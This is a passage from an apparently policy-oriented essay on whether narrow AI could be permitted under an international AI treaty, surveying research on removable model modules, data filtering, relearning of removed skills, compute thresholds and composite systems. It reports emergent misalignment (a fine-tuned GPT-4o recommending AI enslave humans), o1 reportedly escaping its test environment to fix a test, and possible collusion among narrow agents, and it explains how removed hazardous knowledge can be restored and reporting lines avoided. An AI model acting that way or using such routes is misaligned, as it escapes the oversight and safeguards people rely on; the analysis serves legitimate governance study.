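Some researchers try to confine each skill to a known part of a model so that a developer can remove it cleanly. Ordinarily, every training example can adjust every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of those adjustments so that chosen examples changed only a chosen part of the network. They demonstrated this with a network that compressed pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then redrew the pictures from those numbers. They confined the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other.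 A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to a 254-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia. They confined biology knowledge to a small part of each layer and then set that part to zero. For the same level of general knowledge, this removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data, probably because other articles contain some biology. The method required about 5% extra computation.

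In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a shared core. Their main model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch on any combination, which gives 16 versions from one training run. The versions performed about as well as separate models trained without the switched-off subjects, and training five separate models would have taken five times the computation. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models.

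Roland and colleagues also tried an older design with a module for each subject but no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn basic language for itself. The special skills depended on a common foundation, as in the parity result, but in a more realistic setting.

The method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) can start with a model that someone else has already trained. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method copies the experts that the model relies on most for hazardous text, retrains the model so that such text updates only the copies, and later deletes the copies. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, deleting them cut accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%,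 where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. The developer can give authorised users the full model and release the reduced one to the public.

These methods remove a few named subjects from a model that stays general, whereas a developer making a narrow model has to remove everything except one subject. In Roland and colleagues' design, the general core stays on in every version, so a version with only the virology module can still write about cooking.

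Two other studies come closer by keeping only the experts that matter for one field. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) used 25 examples from each field to choose which half of the experts to keep in DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. Without any retraining, the reduced models averaged 66.6 on eight tests, against 67.2 for the full model. Choosing experts at random gave 17.4. This is consistent with the Llama result, where random pruning caught up only after retraining. DeepSeek-R1's division into experts may also have made its skills easier to find.

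But keeping one skill is easier than removing other skills. When Dong and colleagues deleted the experts that ranked highly only for mathematics, the model's score on a mathematics contest fell from 77% to 67%, which is still a strong result.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model trained to split more cleanly into subsets of experts for different fields. During training, all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Keeping only the best quarter of the experts for a field lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about three. The same cuts lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 10 and 15 points. The subsets also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues tested each subset only in its own field, so a biology subset might still be good at history.

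None of these experiments has produced a language model that is strong in one subject and demonstrably poor at the rest. Michaud and colleagues suggest that whether one can be built may depend on what general ability consists of. If general ability is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the skills they want. If it comes from a single method of reasoning applied to everything, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

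### A consortium that supplies narrowed models

If the members opened narrow development, outsiders could soon train good models of proteins or weather. For work that depends on language or broad knowledge, they would want to start from a general model. Existing open-weight models would be good enough for a while, but narrow models built on them would gradually fall behind what the consortium could make.

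The consortium could instead train one large model with removable parts and supply narrowed versions of it, such as a medical version for hospitals and a materials version for manufacturers. This would be cheaper than having each customer train its own model, and no customer would need a large training run or a general model.

As with shared results, the consortium would decide whose problems got attention. A drug company might also have to hand over its private data, unless it received the model's parameters and could train them itself. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they took out a quarter of their model's experts, trained them separately and put them back, which improved the full model. The consortium could let companies train and return parts of its model in the same way, but their work would then strengthen the monopoly's general system.

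How the consortium delivers the model matters even more. If it keeps the model on its own computers and only answers questions, it shares results without letting anyone else do development. If it hands over the parameters, customers gain independence, but they also receive part of the consortium's best general model, and nobody yet knows how to determine how much general ability that part contains. Even if tests found none, the customer might be able to restore it with further training. A model trained only on protein sequences may be weaker, but it has no general ability to restore.

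Supplied models would also need their own legal rules. Aguirre's method counts the computation used to build a parent model, so a hospital that fine-tuned a supplied model for a week could exceed the limit. If members exempted supplied models from the count, they would let outsiders modify descendants of the systems they most wanted to reserve.

The members could avoid most of these problems by opening development from scratch in fields where it works, and offering only answers from the consortium's own models in fields where it does not. That would exclude outsiders from developing much of the software that offices, hospitals and law firms would want, and would make the opening considerably smaller than the phrase "narrow AI" suggests.

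## Can a narrow model, or the methods behind it, be made general?

A company that lawfully trains a model on protein sequences could later train the same model on web pages, and might end up with a general system it had no permission to build. It could also publish a method it invented for proteins, which someone else might then use to build a general system without needing the protein model. A permit that covers only the original training run would not prevent either outcome.

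### Widening a model by further training

Further training can adjust a trained model's parameters to suit new data, and nothing in those parameters fixes what the model is for. To train a protein model on text, its owner would first have to replace its vocabulary of amino acids with one of words, but could keep most of the network. The model might lose some of its skill with proteins during this training. How much training it would need depends mainly on what it had already learned.

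A model may fail a test because it never had the skill or because its developer suppressed it, for example through unlearning, which is further training to make a model do badly at something. An inspector could not tell which from the test results alone, but a model can regain a suppressed skill much faster than it could learn the skill from scratch.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) compared chess models that had never been directly trained to answer a check with models that had learned the skill and then had it removed, for instance by unlearning. All the models learned by predicting the next move in recorded games, where the player to move is in check and has to escape in about 7% of positions. The first group's games included those positions, but Marosi and Antal did not correct the models' predictions there. Once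 full training resumed, the first group needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the second to reach a set standard.

Some of the suppressed skills returned without any relevant training. After one kind of unlearning, models resumed ordinary chess training that still left out checks. Within 12 training steps, they gave 81–91% of the probability to legal escapes rather than to moves that left the king in danger. Models that had never had the skill barely changed.

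Even a skill that a good chess model lacked took little training to add. The most advanced models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would have needed, or up to 7.5% counting a warm-up period. Marosi and Antal also tried a scrambled rule, in which the "right" answer to a check was an arbitrary but consistent move. The two rules were equally hard for a new model to learn. The existing models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so what they had already learned about the rest of chess must have accounted for much of the saving.

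A larger experiment gave a similar result. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. Of the Rust programs it wrote, 18% compiled, compared with 45% for a model trained on the full text. After further training on the full text, equal to 13% of its original training, the filtered model's figure was 37%, compared with 41% for the other model.

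These results support the worry that customers could restore what a consortium had removed from a narrowed general model. The missing skills were easy to restore because the models were already good at related ones, and this became easier as the models improved. A protein model trained from scratch would probably be much harder to broaden, though Marosi and Antal did not try to move a model between such distant subjects.

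### How long filtered gaps last

A developer can also keep a model from learning about a topic by filtering that topic out of the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. That model did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the topic and about as well on other subjects.

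O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing topic, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but these models resisted for 10,000 steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not give the models the missing knowledge either, although it was enough to undo the safeguard used for comparison.

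O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone who can run the first hundred could probably run thousands more. They think getting good data might be the greater obstacle. The texts and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and those cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the real topic. Filtering also did not stop models from using information they were shown, and the filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer.

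In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content, word by word where necessary, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about 30. However, Marosi and Antal note that further training on less than 0.2% of the original number of tokens brought the filtered models level with unfiltered ones.

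In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder for a model to relearn medicine. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, once every 50 training steps, took a step that made the model worse at predicting such text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much further training as a filtered model to match an unfiltered one, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or perhaps twenty novels.

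All of these were language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the approach on models that were narrow from the start. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left out viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, with less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The data were mostly public, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues hoped for hardly existed.

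The table compares these tests with the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start to require approval. The shares come from the formula C = 6ND, except for the protein model, for which Maiwald and colleagues report the computation.

| Study | Model and missing topic | Further training | Result | Share of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters; weapons-related biology | 305 million tokens | Still resisted | About 1/800 |
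| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion; medicine | 0.1 million tokens | Matched unfiltered model | About 1/16,000,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion; medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Matched unfiltered model | About 1/800,000 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion; viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Matched unfiltered model | 1/700 to 1/400 |

The large difference between the first two rows probably has a lot to do with what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when their model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which requires knowing facts. Their models were also larger and had learned more in the first place, so there was more to catch up on.

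Researchers disagree about why the Deep Ignorance models resisted relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of a model's parameters without changing its output can make an unfiltered model relearn more slowly than a filtered one. If so, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is missing. A consortium that classed a model as narrow because it stayed narrow after modest fine-tuning could mistakenly approve a general model whose developer had made it artificially slow to train.

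Filtering might also fail to keep a skill out of a model, if the model can work it out from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question for dangerous abilities. The chess experiments suggest it can happen, at least on a small scale. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When choosing among the legal replies to the first check in a new game, these models picked the move the human had played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models.

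### What a developer could do below the reporting line

Suppose the owner of a narrow model with 7 billion parameters wants to widen it without asking anyone. Rearranging C = 6ND gives the number of tokens that would fit under a limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:

D = C / 6N = 10<sup>22</sup> / (6 × 7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>

That is about 240 billion tokens. At the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, sixteen H100 chips could process them in about three weeks. With the same computation, a larger model could train on fewer tokens: about 42 billion tokens for the largest Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters.

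If the narrow model came from a general one, 240 billion tokens would be ample. That is almost 800 times the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to test their models. It is also enough to add a whole field. In 2023, the developers of Llemma trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on another 200 billion tokens of mathematical material, making it one of the best open mathematics models of its day. By the formula, that took 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, just under the line. The draft's separate limit for models that predate the agreement is ten times higher.

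If the model had only ever seen proteins, its owner would be training a small language model more or less from scratch. The computation involved is a little under half of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models, which they did not expect to compete with the best models of that size. The result would probably write fluent English and answer simple questions, with many mistakes. Anyone can already download Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger general model trained with about 170 times as much computation as the converted model, so nobody would have a reason to convert a protein model into something worse.

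A reporting line at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would therefore work fairly well for preventing people from converting small, truly narrow models into capable general ones, but poorly for preventing them from filling gaps in general models. Even the first would require officials to add up the compute from successive runs. Otherwise, the owner could stay under the line by training on 240 billion tokens in March and another 240 billion in April.

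### Broad effects of narrow training

In the examples so far, developers set out to make a model more general. Training a model on a single subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects, even if its developer didn't intend that.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including recommendations that AI enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

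This experiment changed how the model behaved but gave it no new abilities, since GPT-4o could already write such things. Even so, a hospital that fine-tuned a general model for one narrow job could not assume that the effects would be limited to that job. Filtering the training data would probably not help much. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

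Training in mathematics can improve abilities outside mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained an existing general model with 14 billion parameters in two ways, both using only mathematics problems. In the first, the model tried to solve the problems and received a reward for correct answers. In the second, it imitated worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

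| Test | Before | After rewards for right answers | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Training with rewards improved the model on every test here, while training by imitation made it worse at programming, conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models. The starting model had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the mathematics training probably improved its use of that knowledge. If a consortium allowed a developer to train an existing general model "only on mathematics", the model could therefore become better at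 programming and planning, and a test based on the new training data would not detect the change.

A model trained without any language can also show a trace of generality. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They made up 100 rules for turning one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, such as reversing the string, and wrote the strings in DNA letters. They gave the model several examples of a rule and tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string without further training. Its accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled, and the accuracy of general language models rose in much the same way.

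Aguirre counts learning a new task from examples as part of strong generality, so the result weakens the idea that a model trained on one kind of data can do only one kind of task. But the puzzles were tiny, and Evo 2 did best at copying and small local changes. After a single example, it did worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also can't take instructions in words. A system like this is much closer to AlphaFold than to a chatbot, and these results are weak support for calling it general.

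### How methods spread from narrow to general AI

DeepMind built AlphaGo to play only Go. It learned by imitating the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2017, AlphaZero used one algorithm to master Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, starting from only the rules and without human games. In 2019, MuZero did not need the rules either. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so it could also play dozens of Atari video games.

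At each step from AlphaGo to MuZero, the researchers removed something that tied the method to a particular game. Neither system could hold a conversation, but MuZero's method worked for a much wider range of problems. DeepMind later used a similar approach in AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs. But DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo's style of search while developing its reasoning model, R1, and had trouble scaling it up.

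The transformer spread much further. A team of mostly Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. The following year, OpenAI trained the first GPT model, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in thousands of books. Most of today's general language models use some version of the same design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

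Another advance of that size would undermine a limit on computation. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would achieve what used to take 7.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so the 240 billion tokens in the example would have the effect of about 1.7 trillion. This might happen without any member breaking the agreement, if the advance came from a laboratory that worked only on proteins.

These are two famous successes, picked with hindsight, and most methods for narrow problems probably never leave their field. Lately, methods have tended to move from general AI into narrow fields instead. For example, the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained are transformers. An opening limited to narrow systems could reverse the direction again. Many of the researchers and much of the money now in general AI would move into biology, materials and driving, and more of the new ideas would come from those fields.

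### Deciding which research to forbid

Scher and colleagues' research restrictions are partly meant to prevent advances on the scale of the transformer. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, from a closely related draft, covers five kinds of work:

- better methods for creating frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use
- ways to spread training over many locations or run it on consumer hardware
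- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Members would have to stop banned work, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also treat an unapproved method in a training run as evidence of forbidden research.

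The drafters hope the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that they may have to be somewhat broad within it. Under Article VIII, a research division of the agency would determine how broad by interpreting the categories, answering researchers' questions and adjusting the boundaries as circumstances changed.

Such a committee might have approved the transformer paper in good faith in 2017 and understood its importance only a few years later, when it could no longer withdraw the idea. The paper presented the transformer as a better way to translate, which sounds like the application-specific work that Scher and colleagues want to encourage. Article VIII restricts improvements to the methods used for frontier models, but at the time nobody had built a general language model with a transformer.

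A stricter committee, banning every method that could transfer to general-purpose AI, would ban much of the research that the opening was supposed to allow. Protein models and chatbots now share so much of their design that almost any better way to train one might help with the other. Biologists could still apply existing methods to new data, and might get a lot out of that, but they could do little to improve the methods.

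The committee would also be under pressure. Companies would describe their work as specific to one field, and officials could easily approve it, since the harm from a wrong approval might not show for years. Article VIII gives every member state a representative in the research division, which could review all controlled research. A country whose scientists had found a valuable method would have to show it to its rivals, who would have a say in whether the work could continue.

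Trying a new method on an unrelated problem before publication, and withholding it if it worked, would reduce the guesswork. The transformer would have failed this test, because its inventors had already shown that it could also analyse the grammar of English sentences. Under a general halt, the testing would itself be research that the treaty forbids. A consortium with the right to work on general systems could do it lawfully, but it would receive every promising method before anyone else and could keep the best for itself by declaring them too dangerous to publish.

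## What happens when narrow systems are combined or made to act on their own?

A drug company could put a general language model in charge of three narrow models: one that predicts protein structures, one that predicts toxicity and one that plans chemical syntheses. The result would be a composite system, in which several models and programs together do what none does alone. The company would not have retrained any of the models, so a rule against broadening narrow models through retraining would not apply. The company could also connect a model's output to a laboratory robot, which would carry out steps the model previously only recommended.

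### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for AI that only advises comes from Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticised the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. It has no goal that it could advance by misleading the user.

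Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate from existing data which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can have the program explain its result instead of acting on it, so even a very capable general AI could run as a tool. He thought this would be far safer than running it as an agent, and that such a tool might help people work out how to build safe agents.

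Some people had told him that an AI able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He replied that programmers could run the improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Others worried that a tool might gather data in dangerous ways. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. He had a weaker answer to the worry that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that they might, and said security measures were the way to stop them.

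The two steps accurately describe route planners and most narrow scientific models in use today. But if only the last instruction separates a tool from an agent, anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent by changing that instruction, and an inspector who examined only the model could not tell the tool from the agent.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument is that people slow machines down. If human approval takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine improves.

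Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Branwen adds that people mostly want results. For example, a driver who asks for directions would rather be at the destination already.

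The technical argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose only to answer. With enough data, the best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, and it may do better because choosing actions also helps it learn. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. A model that picks its own training examples, or decides how long to work on a question, can gain similarly.

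The economic argument has held up well. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives customer demand as the reason. But the argument applies mainly where agents are legal. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or stop their adoption, though the pressure to use them would remain. A consortium that opened only tools could expect constant attempts to get around the rule.

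The essay's technical argument proves less than it seems to, because many of its examples are choices inside a computation. One example is attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. AlphaFold uses attention, but this gives it no more power to act in the world. A model that decides which experiment to run next is closer to an agent, but a laboratory could restrict it to a fixed list of experiments.

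Language models complicate Karnofsky's distinction in a different way. Branwen later noted how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training models to be more effective makes them behave more like agents, and cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. *Tools want to become agents* adds a worry about planning tools. If someone asks a very capable one for the best way to use everything she controls, the best plan may be to let the tool run the project, since it is one of the things she controls. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power if it accurately estimated its own usefulness.

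These last three points apply mainly to general models. A weather model cannot recommend itself for anything, because it outputs only quantities such as temperature and wind. Narrow systems that act are also less worrying than general ones that do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, accepts that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. It suggests also restricting each agent's actions to its own field, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. However, it warns that narrow agents might collude. If members opened narrow AI first, they could permit such agents, but each permit would have to specify what the agent may be connected to.

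### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could become fully general without anyone building a general agent. AI already came as services, such as translation and image recognition. AI research is made up of tasks, including designing, training and testing networks, and AI could gradually take over each one. Developing a new service would then become a service too. A collection of services that could develop any service it lacked could eventually handle any task, so as a whole it would be as general as an AGI.

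Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. A program would turn each request and each service into a list of numbers, and send the request to the service whose list pointed in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, q and k:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Real lists have tens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a request to caption a photograph is represented by (3, 4), a captioning service by (4, 3) and a Go program by (4, −3). The request's similarity to the captioning service is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the Go program is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. If nothing scored well, the system would pass the request to a service that trains new models.

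He used translation to show that a service can draw on broad knowledge and still have a limited job. A better translator might need knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate text. Separate services can also check each other's output if they are different enough not to share the same faults.

Drexler conceded that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought the services would make AGI easier to build, so someone probably would build it unless actively prevented. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he asked for more research on when that could happen.

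He offered the model as an alternative to dangerous agents, but a consortium should read it as a warning. If enough narrow services add up to general ability, opening narrow AI one field at a time would eventually open general AI as well. Members might try to prevent this by reserving the services that coordinate other services and those that develop new ones. That could have worked in 2019, because nobody had a good coordinating service then.

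Companies then built general language models before they had anything like a full set of narrow services, whereas Drexler had expected general capability to be assembled from narrow systems. The general models turned out to be good at deciding which program to use for a task, and in mathematics they also overtook the specialized systems. Drexler was right that people would buy AI as a service and link the services together.

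### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a very capable general AI that remains a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data. Another would answer each question by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better.

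The design has progressed since then, though mostly on paper. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set two main requirements for training. First, the training data must separate facts from people's claims. If a company announced that its product was safe, the data would record that the company said so and leave open whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, because that would teach it to steer events.

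The paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors rarely produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The strength of the proof depends on these two expectations, and the paper states what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

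A simple loop could turn the predictor into an agent. A program could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The 2025 paper acknowledges this problem and proposes that Scientist AI also act as a guardrail, estimating the harm from each question or answer and blocking it if the risk is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guarded. The paper adds that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

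In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent:

excess = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. If answering raised the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the excess would be about 2.3, and the system would refuse to answer if its operators had set a lower limit. Any planning or acting would happen in separate code that people could audit. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the predictor in a larger set of safeguards, gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and other, partly independent controls would supplement its assessment.

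This is a reasonable answer for an operator who wants to be safe, but someone else with a copy of the predictor could write the loop and leave out the guardrail. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors working together. A consortium could run Scientist AI on its own computers and give outsiders only the answers that pass the guardrail. But Scientist AI would be a general system, so opening narrow development first would not let outsiders build one.

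### How a general model uses narrow ones

A language model operates other programs by writing text. The developer lists the available tools and describes what each does and what input it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the input. An ordinary program recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working on. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. The tool receives the same input it would get from a person, so the tool's developer may be unable to tell who or what is using it.

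The Virtual Lab, described in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025), is a good example. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some that bound well to the original Covid-19 virus no longer bind well to later variants. To adapt them, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the members of a research group: a principal investigator, an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine-learning specialist and a critic. These agents held "meetings" by responding to each other's text.

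The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones, and chose three programs. The protein language model ESM scored possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins, predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. Each new round started from the best mutants of the previous one.

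| Participant | Work |
|---|---|
| People | Set the goal and the meeting agendas; made and tested the nanobodies |
| GPT-4o | Chose the strategy and the programs, wrote the code to run them, and decided how to combine their scores |
| ESM | Scored mutations by how plausible the resulting protein was |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | Predicted the shape of the nanobody and spike protein together |
| Rosetta (conventional modelling software) | Estimated the strength of binding |

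The process produced 92 designs. More than 90% of them could be made as soluble proteins, and two bound better to one of the recent variants while still binding strongly to the original spike protein. This is a modest success, since binding in a test does not show that a design would work as a treatment. The division of labour matters more here, because GPT-4o could not have predicted the structures reliably by itself, and the specialised programs could not have chosen a project or written code. The study did not include a team of biologists using the same programs without GPT-4o, so it does not show how much the general model added.

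Bran and colleagues (2024) made the opposite comparison in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, testing GPT-4 with and without 18 tools, including literature search and programs for planning reactions. Expert chemists preferred the answers GPT-4 gave with the tools, especially on harder tasks. The system also planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and had a robotic laboratory carry it out.

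More recent systems act for longer with less help. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next round. After about 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein had fallen by about 40%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents needed little specialised software beyond a proof checker.

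How much a narrow tool adds to a general system therefore depends on the field. Mathematicians could remove the specialised AI from these systems and lose little, but protein designers still need structure predictors. Better narrow models in biology would probably make a general model more capable. If members opened biology early because its models are clearly narrow, they would supply the tools that general systems still lack.

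### Coordinators that anyone can download

A consortium could keep new general models to itself, but it could not take back those already released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. GPT-4o, which coordinated the Virtual Lab, came out in May 2024. Anyone who can rent a suitable server can now run a much stronger coordinator, without an account that a company could suspend.

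After the opening, these coordinators could use any narrow model from outsiders on the day it was published. Models that are safe individually can be misused in combination, and testing every combination in advance would soon become impractical. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a coordinator can use the tools in each group in many different orders.

If the ban held, however, the coordinators would improve much more slowly. People could still fine-tune them and write better software around them, but nobody outside the consortium could train a much stronger one. A composite system would then combine up-to-date specialist models with an increasingly outdated coordinator. It might become excellent at designing proteins, as new tools for that kept arriving, but improve little at persuasion or long-term planning. Opening narrow tools would therefore not recreate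 frontier AI in general, but it could do so in fields where performance depends mostly on the quality of the tools. The most worrying of these is AI research, because narrow models that designed better chips or wrote faster training code would help a coordinator build its own replacement.

### Judging the whole system

The most direct remedy is to regulate the combined system instead of its parts. A company that wanted to sell a drug-design service would apply for a permit covering the coordinator, the narrow models, the equipment they control and the steps a person must approve. Officials could test the whole system as customers would use it. They would have to retest it whenever the company added a tool, because one connection to a laboratory robot can change what the system can do.

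This would work for products, which have an owner and paying customers, but not for a combination that someone sets up on a private server for one afternoon. The maker of each narrow model could help by keeping the model on its own computers and recording who uses it and for what. But outsiders would then face the same drawbacks as customers who get only answers from the consortium.

### Adding up the computation behind an output

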